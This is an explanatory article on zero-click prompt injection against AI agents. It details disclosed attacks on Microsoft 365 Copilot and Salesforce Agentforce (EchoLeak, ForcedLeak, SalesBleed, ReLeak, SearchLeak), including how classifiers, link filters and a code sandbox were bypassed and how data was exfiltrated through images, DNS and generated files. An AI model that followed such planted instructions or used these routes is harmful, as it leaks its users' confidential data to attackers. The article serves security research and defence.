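# Securing AI agents against attacks that need no human action

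## AI agents, prompt injection and attacks that need no click

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as a file search, an email client or a payment service. Agents sort inboxes, answer customers and write code, which requires them to read text written by strangers. If an attacker puts instructions in an email or a web page, the model may obey them as though they came from its user. Security researchers call this weakness indirect prompt injection. If the agent can also reach private files and send messages, it may then send those files to someone with no right to them, which is called exfiltration.

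Office security has long relied on people to catch attacks. Staff learn not to open suspicious attachments, and software requires confirmation before it does anything drastic. Some attacks on AI agents give people no chance to step in, because nobody clicks, opens or approves anything between the arrival of the planted text and the loss of the data. Researchers disagree about what should replace the human check, and much of the disagreement is about how agents work.

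### The agent loop

Suppose an office worker tells an agent to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, a task taken from the Microsoft paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). The program around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and her request into a block of text. From this, the model produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here a mailbox search for the project's name. The model cannot run the search itself, so the program runs it, adds the emails it found to the conversation, and passes the whole conversation back to the model. The model then produces a second tool call, for an email to the manager with the summary in its body. The program sends the email and adds a confirmation to the conversation. Finally,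 the model writes a closing reply to the worker, and the loop ends.

The model's context is all the text it receives at a given step. The context grows with every turn of the loop.

The model only ever proposes a tool call. As Costa and colleagues point out, it is up to the application whether to run it. The simplest agents run everything the model asks for, but the loop does contain a point at which ordinary code could refuse, and several defences sit exactly there. What they mostly care about is the consequential action, a tool call that changes something or sends data out, as opposed to one that only reads. (The line blurs a little. A search of the public web looks like pure reading, yet it can show up in the visitor statistics of a site that the attacker runs.)

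An attacker could send the worker an email that mentions the project and includes an instruction to send confidential mail to an outside address. The search returns this email because it mentions the project. When the model next runs, its context holds the developer's instructions, the worker's request, her colleagues' emails and the attacker's instruction, one after another. If the model follows the attacker's instruction, it proposes the tool call the attacker wants, and the program executes it with the worker's access. The mail server receives what appears to be a normal message from an authorised account.

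### Instructions and data in one stream

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe an agent's run as an alternating sequence of prompts and responses (p₁, r₁, p₂, r₂, ...). The model draws each response from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Tool results enter the sequence as prompts, just as the user's request does, which is why a model may follow instructions planted in them. In these terms, prompt injection occurs when an earlier prompt unduly influences a later response. The mathematics does not define "unduly": the emails should influence the summary, for example, but not who receives it. Because each response depends on the whole preceding sequence, text planted in an email that the agent read at its second step still influences its tenth.

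Developers label each message with a role, such as "user" or "tool", but the program then flattens the conversation into a single string, and the role labels become more text inside it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but says they do not create a hard security boundary. A model learns in training to give weight to the labels, but this is only a tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it.

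*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of this tendency with a test of 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and an input. An unrelated instruction, called a probe, is added to one part or the other. A model that separates the two well carries out the probe when it is among the instructions and ignores it when it is in the data. In the earlier study that introduced the test, no model did this reliably, and neither careful prompting nor extra training solved the problem. Those models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the model design that produced the scores is still in general use.

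The relevant part of that design is the embedding. A language model converts each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a list of numbers, and a given token gets the same numbers wherever it came from. "Send" in the worker's request and "send" in the attacker's email enter the model as the same vector. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, build an impossibility argument on this. Imagine an observer who sees one internal representation and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate that any guesser can achieve is

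error = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 if they are identically distributed and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible guesser is still wrong 5% of the time, and only a TV of exactly 1 brings the error to zero. Ordinary instructions and ordinary data share most of their vocabulary, which rules out a TV of 1 at the embedding. The authors add two further observations. Untrusted text flows into the same internal calculations that select the tool call, and a finite amount of training cannot cover the unlimited number of ways to encode one message. They conclude that no mechanism wholly inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

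This result is narrower than it sounds, because the choice of a tool call depends on deeper layers, where a token's representation also reflects its position and its neighbours. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in those layers rather than prove it. The theorem also doesn't limit how often the model errs, so it holds equally for a model that errs once in a billion attempts and one that errs every other time. It does show that any guarantee has to come from something other than the model, and Pant and colleagues expressly exempt designs in which a mechanism outside the model decides on the tool calls.

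*ASIDE* tries to repair the embedding. The method rotates the vector of every data token by a fixed 90 degrees, so that "send" in an email has a different vector from "send" in a request, and then briefly trains the model to use the difference. Zverev and colleagues tested it on open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with no attacks in the training data. Separation scores rose by between 12 and 44 percentage points. The average success rate of indirect attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on the hardest. These were small models with light training, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. Even with every data token unambiguously marked, the models followed more than a third of the planted instructions on the hardest benchmark, which suggests that marking a passage as data is not enough to stop a model from acting on it.

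### The comparison with SQL injection

The programmer Simon Willison named the weakness "prompt injection" in September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had published examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, was asked to translate a sentence but followed an instruction inside it instead, even when the prompt included a warning about such tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, saw an obvious parallel with SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites.

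Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into the middle of a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the name field can therefore extend the command, which may make the database delete a table or reveal its contents. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a blank in it and sending the visitor's text separately as the value for that blank. The text never becomes part of the command, whatever it contains, so nobody has to recognise malicious input.

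In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) place prompt injection among older failures in which control and data share one channel. These include buffer overflows, where attacker data spills into a program's control state, and cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text ends up as code in a web page. They argue that engineers beat the older attacks because "detection lost and structure won". This is a fair description of SQL injection, but it somewhat oversimplifies the history of buffer overflows. According to Pant and colleagues, containing those took about three decades and several layers of partial measures, including non-executable memory.

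Willison at first hoped that prompt injection could be fixed in a similar way to SQL injection, with an interface that accepts instructions and data as separate parameters. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's editing models already had such an interface and was still vulnerable. Four days after his first post, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he judged parameterised prompts "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the language model architecture of the time.

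Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection because a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell a command from a value, while English has no such grammar and developers train models to follow instructions written in plain English. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the British National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a familiar fix. Inside a model, he writes, there is only ever the "next token". He would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a program with privileges that a less privileged party can trick it into misusing. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so he thinks operators should work on reducing the likelihood of an attack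 and the harm a successful one can do. He says there is a good chance that no full fix will come, though this is a forecast rather than a proof. He also notes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and worries that generative AI is following the same pattern.

In Goodside's examples, the person typing to the model was also the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) instead planted instructions in material that a model would retrieve while working for somebody else. They named this method indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. They also warned that an assistant that reads email, can access personal data and can send messages might fall to an attack with no human in the loop.

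### What "zero-click" means

The term zero-click comes from phone spyware. Early versions of Pegasus, a surveillance program from the Israeli company NSO Group, infected a phone when its owner tapped a link in a text message, so a wary owner could avoid it. Later versions infected the phone when its software automatically processed an incoming message, so the owner didn't have to tap anything and often saw nothing.

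The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the industry uses to rate software flaws from 0 to 10, has a field named User Interaction. A value of "None" means that an attacker can exploit the flaw without any other person's involvement, and it raises the score. Version 3 of the system offers only "None" and "Required". Version 4, released in 2023, splits "Required" into "Active", for a deliberate act by the victim, and "Passive", for limited and involuntary involvement.

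An attack is zero-click if the victim takes no action on the attacker's material. An attack on an agent can meet this definition even if the agent's user is doing something else when it happens, as is often the case. There are three cases to distinguish.

In a click-required attack, the victim must act on something the attacker supplied. For example, she might follow a link in a message to a page that feeds instructions to her assistant. These attacks also include tricking a person into pasting a doctored passage into a chatbot, which Greshake and colleagues list as "user-driven" injection.

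A request-triggered attack needs only an ordinary request from the user. The standard example is a worker who asks an agent to summarise her project emails. The agent fetches the attacker's message while doing what she asked, though she never opens it and may not know it exists. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in 2025, allowed an attack of this sort.

An arrival-triggered attack needs no request from a user. The agent runs unattended, perhaps sorting each new email or answering each new support ticket, and the delivery of the attacker's text triggers the attack, even though the worker may be asleep.

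Request-triggered and arrival-triggered attacks both count as zero-click, although a strict scorer under version 4 might rate request-triggered attacks "Passive" and only arrival-triggered ones "None". The classification depends on the whole attack chain, so an attack is click-required if the data leaves only when the user follows a link in the agent's answer, even if planted text took over the agent without anyone's help.

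The scope for arrival-triggered attacks depends on how many agents run unattended. A year or two ago these were mostly business systems. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that each have their own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month subscribers to those paying $20, and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents its rival product, Muse, as a secure and private agent that helps people "proactively". Both products can access emails, logins and calendar events (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026). More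 than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number of agents left running unattended is surely smaller, but both companies market their agents as able to act without a prompt from the user.

### What the defenders assume

Papers that propose defences mostly share a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. A defence's guarantees apply only within its threat model.

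Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages, the model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. They assume that nobody has tampered with the model, but not that it can resist malicious instructions. They do not trust data that tools fetch from outside sources. Their attacker can alter this data and observe the effects of certain tool calls, but cannot observe the exchange between the program and the model. They also treat trust and confidentiality as separate properties. For example, a search of a company database returns confidential, trusted data, and a web search returns public, untrusted data.

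Narisetty and colleagues, who call this threat model standard in the field, aim to protect the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of any data the agent can reach. Their attacker controls at least one untrusted source, knows which defence is in place and adapts to it, but cannot alter the model's weights or the code that enforces the rules. They also trust fewer sources, treating every tool result, other agents' output and the agent's own saved memory as untrusted. That makes the company database untrusted too, and there is a good practical reason to agree, since customer records are full of text that customers typed.

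Even the trusted part is vulnerable, because a user can paste in a passage from a stranger, which the system will then treat as her own words. Failures can also occur without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note that a model working only with trusted data can still misinterpret a user's request or make an unnecessary tool call, with much the same consequences.

People who accept these assumptions hold four positions on what should replace the human check. Some think developers should train models to resist planted instructions and add layers of filters, accepting that some attacks will get through. Others think software should track where every piece of data came from and use ordinary code to limit which actions the data may influence, based on its origin. A third group would restrict what an agent can do, so that a hijacked agent has little to steal and few ways to send it anywhere. The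 fourth group would keep the human check but have the agent ask for approval far less often, and only where a person's answer is likely to be meaningful.

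## Documented zero-click vulnerabilities, 2025 to 2026

Security companies found nearly all the flaws in this section by deliberately attacking commercial products. They customarily report a flaw privately to the product's maker and publish it only after it is repaired. A confirmed flaw usually receives a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Most of the cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot or Salesforce's Agentforce.

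### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions inside Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. Before the model responds, the software searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats and adds relevant material to the model's context, a process called retrieval-augmented generation. Only people inside an organisation can ask its Copilot questions, but the search also covers incoming email, which anyone can send.

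In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, used that opening to build a working attack. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how one email from a stranger could make Copilot leak private data even if the employee never opened it. The researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public documents, Microsoft had begun repairs by April and finished them in May on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft published an advisory for the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June, the day Aim Labs made its findings public.

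Microsoft's first safeguard for Copilot was a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions and block them before they reach the main model. Reddy and Gujral think it would have caught a crude attempt, such as a message that addresses Copilot by name and tells it to ignore its instructions. Aim Labs' email read like an ordinary note to the employee, and the classifier let it through. Ravia largely blames a shortage of training data, since real injections vary so much in subject, tone and language. He also concedes that the problem is partly inherent. Office email is full of genuine requests to work with documents, so an instruction meant for the model can look just like one meant for the reader.

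The hijacked model then needed a way to get data out. Copilot could not send email on its own at the time, but a web address can carry data in its text, and whoever runs a site can see every address that browsers request from it. Microsoft had foreseen this, and its software removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the employee saw them. Removing links barely inconveniences users, but the defense failed because it covered only some of the ways to write a link. Reddy and Gujral note that if the researchers had stopped at this point, the attack would still have needed a click.

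A browser opens a link only when somebody clicks on it, but it loads images automatically. The researchers therefore had Copilot include an image in its answer, and the link filter missed that as well. The page also had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which it may load images. The browser enforces this list regardless of what the model writes, so it blocked requests to unknown sites. But the list included many Microsoft services, some of which would fetch an outside address on a visitor's behalf. The first such service the researchers found, in SharePoint, worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A second, in Teams, required no action from the victim, which made the attack zero-click.

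Copilot normally cites the sources behind an answer, which might have led an alert employee back to the strange email. The planted text suppressed those citations too. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

The link filter and the image list were deterministic rules, and nothing in the email changed how they worked. They failed because their programmers had not thought of every way of writing a link, or of every approved service that could pass a request on. Any attempt to solve the problem with ordinary code outside the model faces the same difficulty. An attacker can't persuade such code to ignore its rules, but the rules still have to cover every route by which data could leave.

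#### What the victim did, and what she could lose

An attacker using EchoLeak could take anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far, the emails and files that Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and her organisation. The attacker could not empty a whole mailbox, because the emails and files exposed depended on what the user's question had brought in. A question about a confidential project, for example, put confidential files at risk.

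EchoLeak was a request-triggered attack, because it worked only when the victim asked Copilot a question. Reddy and Gujral list among their assumptions that she will at least occasionally use Copilot in her normal work, for instance to summarise recent emails, though The Next Web and many other news outlets reported that the attack needed no user interaction at all. In principle, her question also had to cause Copilot to retrieve the planted email. Ravia's team mostly solved this problem by making a single email match questions on many subjects.

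Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Employees who never used Copilot were safe, but a company that pays for Copilot presumably wants its staff to use it.

The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which is rated "critical". Intruder's tracking page, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also shows a score of 7.5, with User Interaction set to "None". The lower score assumes an attack that exposes a great deal of data but doesn't alter or disable anything. Under version 3 of the scoring system, an employee's routine question evidently doesn't count as interaction.

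#### Was it new?

Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack on a major AI product and coined the term "LLM scope violation" for its central step, in which untrusted text from outside an organisation causes a model to pick out trusted data from inside it. The violation, as Ravia explains it, amounts to the confused deputy problem that David C describes.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog entry that takes its title from Ravia's report, saw less novelty in the attack, calling it an extended variant of ones already seen "in a dozen different products". A history of the technique by Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, goes back to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used planted instructions and an automatically loaded image to get data out of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Zenity also applies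 the term "zero-click" to a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot that its own technology chief, Michael Bargury, gave at the Black Hat security conference in 2024.

Ravia replies that earlier attacks either relied on the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or tightly limited what data could leave. The claim to be first may well be true in that narrower sense. But Microsoft had had two years to study the automatic image method.

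Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's fixes include stripping certain links and images from outside messages before the model reads them. Microsoft also reportedly let organisations stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. The second measure is more thorough, but it makes Copilot less useful to people who work mostly with outsiders.

### Public forms: ForcedLeak and SalesBleed

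Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers. Its Agentforce agents read those records and act on them. Many companies also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which turns the answers on a website contact form into a new record of a possible customer, or "lead". The form has to accept text from strangers, so an attacker can submit text without having an employee's email address.

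In 2025 another security company, Noma Security, found that a visitor could put instructions for the agent in the form's description field. The text stayed in the database, and when an employee later had the agent process the lead, the agent followed the instructions and leaked customer data. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak. *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025) gives its severity as 9.4 and reports that Noma informed Salesforce on 28 July and that Salesforce had patched it by 8 September.

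Salesforce's main remedy was to enforce a list of trusted web addresses to which its agents may send requests. According to The Hacker News (2025), the list is meant to keep sensitive data from leaving after an injection has succeeded; it does not prevent the injection. Customers were also advised to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions, since planted text can remain in a database indefinitely. Ravia told The Hacker News that he considered ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce.

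A year later, researchers at Zenity exploited the same form. They reported the new flaws, which they called SalesBleed, to Salesforce in June 2026. Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes the attack based on Zenity's report. The planted text made the agent query customer accounts and send out company names and deal sizes. Zenity's researchers said they could have requested any data the agent's query tool could access, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts.

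In SalesBleed, the data left through the domain name system, which computers use to find the numerical address behind a site's name. Salesforce had enforced a list of trusted addresses after ForcedLeak, and its software was supposed to remove any other links from the agent's output, but the researchers found a way past the removal step. The repair in August closed this gap, although an agent might still follow instructions in a lead.

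Besides stealing data, an attacker exploiting SalesBleed could use the agent to post phishing messages in a company's Slack, its internal chat system, according to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026). Phishing messages try to trick people into giving up passwords or clicking on something harmful. These would have come from the company's own agent, in a channel where employees expect to hear from colleagues.

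Accounts of SalesBleed differ slightly on what triggered it. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, writes that the instructions stayed inactive until an employee asked the agent to process the record. Poireault writes only that the agent processed it "as part of normal business operations". By Antipov's account, the attack was request-triggered, like EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. The same weakness would presumably have allowed an arrival-triggered attack if a company had set its agent to handle each new lead automatically.

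Between these two cases, in April 2026, Capsule Security reported that public forms could be used to attack both Agentforce and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that both vendors issued patches. The previous July, Sharbat (2025) described in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, written for Zenity, how hijacking a Copilot Studio agent led to what he called full data exfiltration.

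### ReLeak

In September 2025, the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security, whose team had found EchoLeak. The team examined Microsoft 365 Copilot again in summer 2026, and on 3 December 2026 *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on it.

All three begin as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot fetches when the employee asks an ordinary work question. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) confirms that the victim did not have to open the message, click a link or approve a permission. Microsoft's protections against injection, including those it had improved since EchoLeak, stopped none of the three.

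*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the attacks differ in how the data gets out. One used an image in Copilot's answer. When the employee's browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing service fetched it from the attacker's server, passing along the stolen data. EchoLeak got data out the same way, but through Teams instead of Bing.

Another attack used Copilot's ability to create documents. The hijacked model saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data embedded in it. Microsoft's background processing later opened the file, which leaked the data. Controls on the chat window could not have caught this, because the request came from Microsoft's servers, not the employee's browser.

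The most direct of the three attacks used Copilot's code interpreter, which lets the model write and run small programs. Microsoft runs these programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network access. The researchers bypassed this isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) points out that Microsoft had documented the network block. A customer who read the documentation before deciding to trust the tool would have relied on a protection that could be bypassed.

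Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the document flaw on 11 November and the Bing flaw on 15 November, all on its own servers. The Bing flaw therefore stayed open for at least twelve weeks after Microsoft learned of it, despite its close resemblance to EchoLeak. Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. They say such flaws recur because Copilot cannot reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions, a weakness common to all the cases here. They add that each new Copilot ability, such as displaying images, writing files and running code, has become another way for data to leak.

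### Attacks that need one click

SearchLeak is not strictly a zero-click vulnerability, because the victim had to click a link. The data security company Varonis disclosed it on 15 June 2026, and it also affects Microsoft 365 Copilot, specifically the Enterprise Search feature. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), an attacker could obtain emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. The link carried the attacker's instructions into Copilot, so the attack did not depend on Copilot finding a planted email. The data then got out through two older kinds of web flaw, a timing error in the code that removes unsafe content from a page and a server that would make requests on an attacker's behalf.

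The Next Web connects SearchLeak with Reprompt, an earlier attack by one of the same researchers that used the same one-click technique on the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft received the report on Reprompt in August 2025 and patched the flaw in January 2026, but the extra protections in the business version did not prevent SearchLeak a few months later.

Microsoft and the US government's National Vulnerability Database disagree about whether SearchLeak requires user interaction. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave the flaw 6.5, a medium score, because a user had to do something. The database gave it 7.5 on the view that no interaction was necessary. Varonis called it critical. Microsoft's reading of the interaction field seems correct, since Varonis's own headline describes a "one-click" weapon. But requiring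 one click may not justify such a large reduction in the score, because people do click on links, and Copilot needed no further help after this click.

The table below compares the five best-documented cases. ReLeak's three attacks share a row because they differ only in how the stolen data leaves the system.

| Case | Way in | Trigger | What the agent could reach | Way out | Fix | Human involvement |
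|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | Email from outside | An ordinary question to Copilot | Anything in the context, including fetched emails, files and chats | Image loaded through an approved Microsoft service | Microsoft's servers, May 2025 | Routine request; no action on the email |
| ForcedLeak (2025) | Public web form | An employee has the agent process the lead | Customer records | Request to an outside address | Enforced list of trusted addresses, by 8 September 2025 | Routine request; no action on the planted text |
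| SalesBleed (2026) | Public web form | The agent processes the lead | Whatever the query tool can read, such as accounts and contacts | Domain name lookups that the link control missed | Gap in the link control closed, 18 August 2026 | Routine request, or possibly none |
| ReLeak (2026) | Email from outside | An ordinary question to Copilot | Confidential data available to Copilot | Image, generated document, or code interpreter | Microsoft's servers, September to November 2026 | Routine request; no action on the email |
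| SearchLeak (2026) | Link sent to the victim | The victim clicks | Emails, login codes, meeting details, files | Server that made requests for the attacker | Microsoft, by June 2026 | One click on the attacker's link |

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers built and reported all five attacks in the table, and the published accounts name no victims. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Cato says it knows of no case in which anyone exploited ReLeak.

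The full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the "first real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real, but the attack was a proof of concept, which Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce. A machine-written passage in the OECD's entry on the April 2026 flaws classifies them as an incident that caused direct harm, on the ground that somebody exploited them in practice. Yet the entry's summary mentions only Capsule Security's discovery of the flaws and the patches that followed. The software most likely misclassified a researcher's test as a real attack.

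It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of known victims is. Aim Labs designed its email so that the target would notice nothing, and the stolen data left through a Microsoft service, where it would not have stood out as traffic to a strange address. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to look for traces, so its customers mostly have to take its word. Still, "no known exploitation" is better evidence from a company that holds the records than from an outsider. Cato's statement about ReLeak is weaker evidence because the company can report only what has come to its attention.

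These flaws are also weak evidence of how often criminals try such attacks. Researchers pick famous products and test them until they find a flaw, which is a good way to learn what attacks are possible. Microsoft and Salesforce may be prominent in the table only because they attract the most researchers.

The companies that reported these vulnerabilities also have a commercial interest in them. Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim Labs' own guardrails against scope violations, and Cato, Zenity, Noma, Capsule and Varonis are all security companies. Such companies have good reason to describe their discoveries as the first or as critical, and to stress that existing protections are inadequate. There is independent support for the central facts, however. Microsoft and Salesforce changed their products in response, which they are unlikely to have done if the flaws weren't real, and the vulnerability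 records for EchoLeak are public. Claims about novelty, severity and which product would have helped deserve more caution.

### The pattern behind the cases

Poireault reports that Zenity's researchers think the danger extends to any agent that processes records from untrusted outsiders, can show its users links, images or other rich content, and has tools that reach sensitive data. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agentforce come from different companies, but both fit this description. So do many other agents, because all three capabilities are useful. A sales agent, for example, needs to read enquiries from strangers and look up customers.

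In EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, SalesBleed and ReLeak, the planted text came in through a channel that an organisation deliberately keeps open to the public. An employee then asked a question or had a record processed as part of her normal work, without ever seeing the attacker's material or having a chance to judge it. The data rarely left through an action that looked like a decision to send it. EchoLeak needed no email tool because displaying an answer was enough, and one of the ReLeak attacks was completed when a Microsoft server opened a saved file. A system that asked for permission only before sending an email would not have stopped either of them. Security controls therefore have to treat showing an image and saving a document as consequential actions, although most people would regard them as harmless.

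Data escaped mostly through kinds of flaws that web developers have known about for years, such as servers that fetch addresses at an outsider's request and filters that miss links written in an unusual way. The Next Web argues that prompt injection makes such flaws dangerous again, because it gives an outsider influence over a program that already runs inside an organisation and has access to its data. A flawed image filter, for example, matters much less when only employees can decide which images appear.

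The repairs also mostly targeted the routes by which data could leave. Salesforce restricted where its agents could send requests, then fixed the restriction when data leaked past it. Microsoft closed the route through Teams, and a year later the same researchers got data out through Bing. Each repair stopped a working attack, but the model may still follow instructions in whatever it reads, so the next overlooked route is likely to be exploitable in the same way.

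## Why user training and consent prompts stop working

Companies have long used training, warnings and permission prompts to protect their staff from malicious email and software. Employees take phishing courses, see banners on outside email and learn to check a link before clicking it. They agree to a program's permissions when they install it, and some programs ask again before each risky action. All of these practices need a person to act at a particular moment. When an agent does the work, that moment may never come, it may come months before the attack, or software may act in the person's place.

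### Phishing training

Phishing training assumes that an employee will read a message, notice something wrong with it and decide not to click. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such training helps at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. During 2023 the centre sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email in each of eight months, and anyone who clicked the link failed.

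The centre assigned employees at random to five groups of about 3,950. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, a click opened a training page with either general advice or advice about that email, as plain text or as an interactive exercise. Employees received ten different emails in varying orders, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from how convincing each email was.

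Employees in the training groups clicked on about 17 fewer of every 1,000 phishing emails than the control group. After adjustment for the email, the month and past clicks, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of email mattered far more. A fake password notice fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. How recently someone had taken the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

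One likely reason is that few employees read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think carefulness doesn't fully explain the difference, because employees who finished the plain-text version did no better afterwards.

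This trial covered a single medical centre, but two earlier randomised workplace trials were no more encouraging. One found no significant benefit, and the other, with 14,000 employees over 15 months, found that trained staff did slightly worse. Laboratory studies had been more favourable, perhaps because volunteers actually study the material. The San Diego data covers clicks but not reports to the security team, so training might have benefits the trial could not detect.

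Even perfect training would not help against a zero-click attack. The target of EchoLeak never had to open the attacker's email, so her skill at spotting fakes made no difference. The attacker's odds also improve. In a typical month of the trial, about 90% of employees did not click, and many real phishing emails fail the same way. But an agent that searches a mailbox reads whatever the search returns, including messages its user would have deleted at a glance.

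### Warning banners and link checks

Many companies put a banner on email from outside the organisation, hoping to make readers more sceptical of the message. The San Diego trial did not test banners. The nearest evidence in Ho and colleagues' review of earlier work is a study in which emails that only warned staff of consequences for failing worked as well as training. This suggests that most of the benefit of training comes from being reminded. A banner is also a reminder, but it appears on every outside message, and people tire of constant warnings.

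If an agent summarises the email, the employee sees the summary and not the banner. The banner's text may reach the model, but only as another line in the context, next to the attacker's instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built a kind of banner for the model itself. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a program that scans web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions and, if a result looks suspicious, adds a warning to the context before the agent reads that result. The model, rather than a person, then has to heed the warning.

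Checking a link before clicking works only if nothing happens before the click and the address shows where the data will go. Neither was true in EchoLeak, because the image loaded automatically from the address of a familiar Microsoft service. Checking links still helps against attacks that need a click, but it helps less when the link opens the company's own AI assistant, as in SearchLeak, because the address is then presumably genuine.

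Software was opening links on people's behalf well before agents arrived. Email security systems, for example, visit links to check for threats. During two early months of the San Diego trial, a wrong setting let Microsoft's system visit links in some of the simulated emails. The researchers had to discard every click from Microsoft's network because they could not assume a person had made it.

### Consent at installation

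People who install a program are expected to decide whether they trust its maker and whether to allow the access it requires. With an agent, they decide before the attacker has written anything, and for one tool at a time. A February 2026 dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions centered on how much this consent covers.

Claude Desktop Extensions connect Claude's desktop program to calendars, files and other software on the user's computer. The browser security company LayerX found that text in a Google Calendar event could lead Claude to run an attacker's code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the flaw affected 50 extensions and could reach more than 10,000 users. LayerX gave it the maximum severity score of 10.

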